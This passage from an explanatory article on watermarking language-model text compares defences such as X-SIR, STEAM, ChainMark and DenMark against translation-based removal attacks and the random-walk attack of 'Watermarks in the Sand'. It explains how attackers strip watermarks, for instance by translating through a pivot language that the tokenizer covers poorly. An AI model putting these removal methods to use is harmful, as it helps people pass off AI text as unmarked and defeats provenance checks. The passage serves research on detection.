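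The argument is weaker for translation in general, because translating an answer takes less knowledge than producing it. A system can translate an explanation of why the sky is blue without being able to work out the physics. Ganesan's translator had 418 million parameters, about a seventeenth of Baichuan's size. Al Ghanim and colleagues also used small, freely available translation models.

In tests by Ng and colleagues, Unigram and SynthID texts scored between 0.94 and 0.96 after two translations, on a similarity scale where 1 is a perfect match. Texts from a third watermark, which were harder to read to begin with, scored only 0.80 to 0.83 with the same translators, and translating them through German produced nearly unreadable text. A small translator may therefore be good enough for a plain factual answer between well-supported languages, but an attacker who wants a polished essay, or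 works in a language with few good translators, risks losing more quality.

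## Defences against removal by translation

After CWRA, the detector reads words that the watermarked model never wrote. The watermark can survive only if the colour of each word carries over to its translation. He and colleagues identify two conditions for this:

1. Words that translate each other must have the same colour.
2. Contexts with the same meaning must produce the same split of the vocabulary into green and red.

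Suppose the model writes "black cat", choosing "cat" partly because it is green after "black". A translator turns this into the German "schwarze Katze". The detector can find the signal only if "Katze" is green after "schwarze".

If only the first condition holds, "cat" and "Katze" are both green after "black", but "schwarze" produces an unrelated split in which both may be red. If only the second holds, "black" and "schwarze" produce the same split, in which "cat" is green, but "Katze" may be red. Either way, "Katze" is green with probability γ, as in unmarked text, and it is sure to be green only when both conditions hold.

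Unigram meets the second condition automatically because its green-red split never changes. Giving translations the same colour would also meet the first, but it would make the secret list easier to work out, because an attacker who learned a word's colour in one language would also know the colour of its translations.

### How SIR matches green lists to meaning

Liu and colleagues designed SIR to survive paraphrasing, but its mechanism also partly meets the second condition. At each step, an embedding model converts all the text so far into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A small neural network converts this embedding into one bias for every token in the vocabulary. Almost every bias is close to +1 or −1, so the tokens with positive biases act as the green list. The code multiplies the biases by δ and adds the results to the model's scores.

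Liu and colleagues trained the small network towards two goals. First, texts with similar embeddings should get similar biases. Embedding similarities usually fall between 0 and 1, which would make all the green lists resemble one another, so the training procedure stretches them to run from −1 to 1. Second, each context should make about half the vocabulary green, and each token should be green in about half of all contexts, so that an attacker can't find green words by counting.

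The detector averages the biases of the tokens in the text. If 60% are green, the average is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, while unmarked text should average about 0. This balance comes from training rather than a random hash, and Liu and colleagues warn that they cannot guarantee it for text unlike the training data. The false-alarm rate is therefore less certain than KGW's.

SIR's original embedding model handled only English, so He and colleagues replaced it with a multilingual one to make "black" and "schwarze" lead to similar biases. But the network still gave "cat" and "Katze" separate biases, which left the first condition unmet and helps explain why SIR lost most of its signal in translation.

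### X-SIR

X-SIR adds the missing condition by colouring groups of words instead of single tokens:

1. Treat every token in the model's vocabulary as a point in a network.
2. Go through a bilingual dictionary and link two tokens whenever they appear as an entry, such as "cat" and "Katze".
3. Put all tokens that are connected, directly or through other tokens, into one cluster. A token with no links forms a cluster of its own.
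4. Train SIR's network to produce one bias per cluster, and give that bias to every token in the cluster.

The third step can group words that are not translations of each other. German "Bank" means both "bank" and "bench", so a dictionary with both entries would put the two English words in the same cluster.

He et al. tested X-SIR on Baichuan-7B with a dictionary covering English, Chinese, Japanese, French and German. Compared with SIR, it raised the true-positive rate by 0.448 and the AUC by 0.221 on average. These averages cover English answers translated into Chinese or Japanese, and CWRA with Chinese as the pivot. They exclude French and German, where X-SIR did worse. In those languages, the scores before and after translation became more closely correlated, but the relative error did not improve.

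He and colleagues attribute the difference to Baichuan's vocabulary, which covers Chinese and Japanese better than French and German. X-SIR can link only words that the vocabulary contains as single tokens. If the tokenizer splits a word into fragments, the dictionary has no entries for them, so their colours are unrelated to those of the translation. An attacker can exploit this by choosing a pivot language that the vocabulary covers poorly.

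The clusters did not noticeably harm the writing in He and colleagues' tests. X-SIR had a higher ROUGE-1 score than SIR on summaries (15.65 against 13.34) and about the same score on answers. Al Ghanim and colleagues got worse results when they asked GPT-4o-mini to compare marked and unmarked texts. It rated X-SIR's text at least as good as the unmarked version in only 26% to 35% of cases, depending on the language, compared with 47% to 57% for KGW. But they set X-SIR's δ to 2, twice the original value, which strengthens the watermark but lowers quality.

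### Why X-SIR falls short

Al Ghanim and colleagues found that X-SIR remained vulnerable when they translated finished answers, especially with Chinese and Arabic. Translation into English preserved more of the signal than translation out of English, which they attribute to X-SIR's clusters grouping English words more consistently than words in other languages. They also blame its reliance on exact dictionary matches, which can leave words with similar meanings unconnected. The dictionary used by He and colleagues had no Arabic entries, which might explain the Arabic result but not the Chinese one.

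Mohamed and Gubri extended the dictionary to 17 languages besides English and found the same weakness. They had Aya-23-8B, a multilingual model, write in English and used Google Translate for the attack. X-SIR's average AUC was 0.786 for the five languages with the richest dictionaries, 0.721 for a middle group and 0.689 for the six with the poorest. Tamil had the lowest AUC, at 0.560. Across three models, languages with more whole words in the model's vocabulary had higher AUCs. In Hebrew, only 0.13% of the dictionary's words were single tokens.

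A second experiment casts doubt on whether the clusters helped at all. Mohamed and Gubri tested X-SIR on translations into one of the five original languages, with and without that language in the dictionary. Including the language raised the average AUC over 16 language pairs by about 0.01 with Aya and lowered it by 0.025 with Llama-3.2-1B. The large gain on Baichuan may therefore depend on that model's vocabulary.

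At a 1% false-alarm rate, X-SIR with Aya detected fewer translated texts than undefended KGW in all 17 languages. The comparison favours KGW, because its δ was 2 and X-SIR's was 1. But of the two published configurations, KGW was still the better choice for detecting translated text.

X-SIR did better against CWRA, the attack He and colleagues designed it to resist. Averaged over the 17 pivot languages, Mohamed and Gubri's results give an AUC of 0.78 for Aya, compared with 0.73 when Aya wrote in English and the attacker translated the answer. For Llama-3.2-1B, the averages are 0.87 and 0.68. This fits Al Ghanim and colleagues' finding, because CWRA's last step translates into English. But at a 1% false-alarm rate, X-SIR detected only about one in five of Aya's texts after CWRA.

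### Translating the text back before testing it

Al Ghanim and colleagues suggest translating non-English text into English before running X-SIR's detector. Mohamed and Gubri developed a more general version, called STEAM, which changes only the detector. It translates the suspect text into a set of candidate languages, computes a z-score for each translation and for the text as received, and keeps the highest. If the model wrote in English and someone translated the answer into Tamil, translating it back into English should recover some of the original words in their original order.

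The detector must adjust the scores before it can compare languages. Tokenizers break some scripts into very small pieces, and one such piece made up 21.5% of all tokens in the Tamil texts with Llama-3.2's tokenizer. If the key makes that piece green, all Tamil text scores highly. STEAM therefore subtracts each language's average z-score, measured on 500 human-written texts translated into that language. The highest score came from the correct language in 83.5% of cases with this adjustment and 38.6% without it.

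The table shows results for five of the 17 languages with Aya and a KGW watermark, from the first version of the paper.

| Answer translated into | AUC, KGW alone | AUC, X-SIR | AUC, KGW with STEAM | Detected at 1% false alarms, KGW alone | Detected at 1% false alarms, KGW with STEAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch | 0.767 | 0.823 | 0.983 | 29.0% | 82.2% |
| French | 0.746 | 0.791 | 0.966 | 22.4% | 75.2% |
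| Hindi | 0.614 | 0.616 | 0.949 | 12.0% | 65.0% |
| Tamil | 0.575 | 0.560 | 0.885 | 8.2% | 41.4% |
| Korean | 0.730 | 0.719 | 0.834 | 21.0% | 29.2% |

STEAM works only if it tries the language the model wrote in. When Mohamed and Gubri left that language out, the AUC fell to between 0.75 and 0.78, little better than KGW alone. Their revised version, presented at ICML in 2026, can choose from 133 languages. It tests three first, then uses their scores and the languages' similarity in grammar and sound to decide which to try next, up to 20 in total. Translating a text 20 times is free with Google Translate and costs $0.06 to $0.22 with the language models Mohamed and Gubri priced.

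The method also needs a translation that is close enough to the original. STEAM re-translates a text that has already been translated, so it can recover only as much signal as survives re-translation. The amount that survives varied greatly between the studies described earlier. Mohamed and Gubri also tried DeepSeek-V3.2 as the detector's translator, and it worked better than Google Translate in most languages. But the attacker always used Google Translate, so the test does not cover someone who asks a chat model for a loose translation. STEAM is not meant to counter paraphrasing.

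A second translation weakened detection considerably. After one translation, the revised version detected 55% to 59% of texts at a 1% false-alarm rate, depending on the group of languages. When the attacker translated the text again, into German, Korean or Bengali, detection fell to between 16% and 40%. A provider that must keep false alarms rare would therefore miss most of these texts, although Mohamed and Gubri describe STEAM as robust to this attack because the AUC stayed above 0.80.

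STEAM detected 88% of the shortest third of the texts that had been through French, but only 32% of the longest third, although a watermark should be easier to find in longer text. The language adjustment may be one cause. If unmarked text in some language has a constant surplus of green tokens, its z-score grows with length, so subtracting a single average removes too little from long texts.

Mohamed and Gubri ran CWRA only against X-SIR, not against STEAM. STEAM should work in much the same way against CWRA, because CWRA also ends with a single translation of watermarked text. To check an English text produced with Chinese as the pivot, the detector would have to translate it into Chinese and look for the watermark in the Chinese tokens.

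### The cost of trying many languages

Each extra language tested raises the chance that an unmarked text will score highly by luck. With 20 tests at a threshold of 4, the false-alarm rate can rise from about 1 in 32,000 to about 1 in 1,600.

A Bonferroni correction keeps the overall false-alarm rate within its limit by dividing that limit by the number of tests. For 20 candidates, the z-score threshold rises from 4 to about 4.66. In a 200-token text with γ = 0.25, the detector would then need 79 green tokens instead of 75. With the same share of green tokens, a text would have to be about 36% longer to reach the higher threshold.

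The revised version of STEAM uses earlier scores to choose later languages, so correcting for only the 20 languages it tries may not be enough. Correcting for all 133 is safe and raises the threshold to about 5.04, which requires 81 green tokens or a text about 59% longer. This makes detection only modestly harder if translating back recovers a strong signal, but it could rule out detection in short texts.

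STEAM does not make this correction. The published detection rates do not need it as long as the unmarked texts went through the same search, because Mohamed and Gubri set the threshold from measured scores. A provider using the theoretical threshold of 4 would need it.

### Newer designs and the attacks they faced

*ChainMark* (Li-Chen and Kim, 2026) reports strong results against re-translation, which is a different test from CWRA. A secret key permanently assigns every token to one of five groups arranged in a circle. At about half the positions, where the model is least certain of the next word, the watermark allows only tokens from the group after the current one. The detector counts how often the text moves forward by exactly one group, which unmarked text should do about a fifth of the time.

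Li-Chen and Kim generated 1,200 texts of 200 tokens with three chat models and translated them into Chinese and back. ChainMark's detector still found 72.8%, compared with 19.4% for KGW. But KGW's detector had found only 74.8% before the attack, far below the 99.4% in Kirchenbauer and colleagues' tests, so its signal was already weaker before translation. ChainMark also constrains the model much more forcefully, banning four-fifths of the vocabulary at the positions it marks. The perplexity of its text, a measure of how improbable the text is under the model, was about twice that of KGW's (3.66 against 1.93). The false-alarm rate at the threshold used was 1.7% to 2.0%, not the intended 1%.

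ChainMark would probably fail against CWRA for the same reason as Unigram: the key assigns a word and its translation to groups independently.

*DenMark* (Ma, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a watermark that might survive translation because it marks the meaning of the text instead of colouring words. It is for diffusion language models, which start with a row of blanks and fill them in any order. DenMark divides the output into regions of fixed length and uses the key to derive secret directions in embedding space for each region. As the model fills a region, DenMark tries several updates, temporarily completes the region for each, and keeps the update whose completed region lies closest in meaning to those directions. The detector embeds each region and measures the same match.

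Rewriting changes the length of a passage, which moves the boundaries between regions. DenMark's detector therefore tries several region sizes, and it applies the Bonferroni correction that STEAM lacks. DenMark had the best detection rates in 46 of 48 combinations of model, dataset and attack, but the four attacks (paraphrasing, rewriting, compression and expansion) all left the text in its original language. Its resistance to CWRA would depend on how closely its embedding model matched a text with its translation.

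### What no watermark can guarantee

Better translation defences cannot make a watermark resistant to every attack. Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023) prove this in *Watermarks in the Sand*, assuming that the attacker can do two things. The attacker must be able to judge whether a changed text is still a good answer to the prompt, and to make random changes that preserve quality often enough and can, over many steps, turn any good answer into almost any other.

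The attack makes one small change at a time, for example by replacing a short passage with another model's wording. It keeps the change if the text is still good and otherwise undoes it. After enough steps, the result is close to a random draw from all good answers and barely depends on the starting text. It is also nearly independent of the key, so the detector flags it only about as often as it flags unmarked text. The attacker doesn't need to know the key or how the watermark works.

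The proof by Zhang and colleagues rules out what they call strong watermarking, in which no attacker with realistic computing power can remove the mark without substantially harming the text. It covers watermarks based on meaning as well as those based on word choice. They also ran the attack against KGW, Unigram and a third scheme, and it removed all three watermarks with only minor loss of quality. The attacker's models can be weaker than the watermarked one, because judging an answer is often easier than writing it. The proof's assumptions should become easier to satisfy as models improve.

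The proof does not rule out weaker guarantees, because it lets the attacker make as many changes as necessary. A watermark can provably survive a limited number of edits, as Zhao and colleagues showed for Unigram. It could also survive one reasonably literal translation, which is roughly what STEAM aims for. The proof's assumptions can also fail, for instance when an attacker cannot tell whether a change has introduced an error into a technical answer. The attack in the proof requires many rounds of rewriting and checking, while CWRA takes only two translations, so a defence against CWRA would still make removal take more work.
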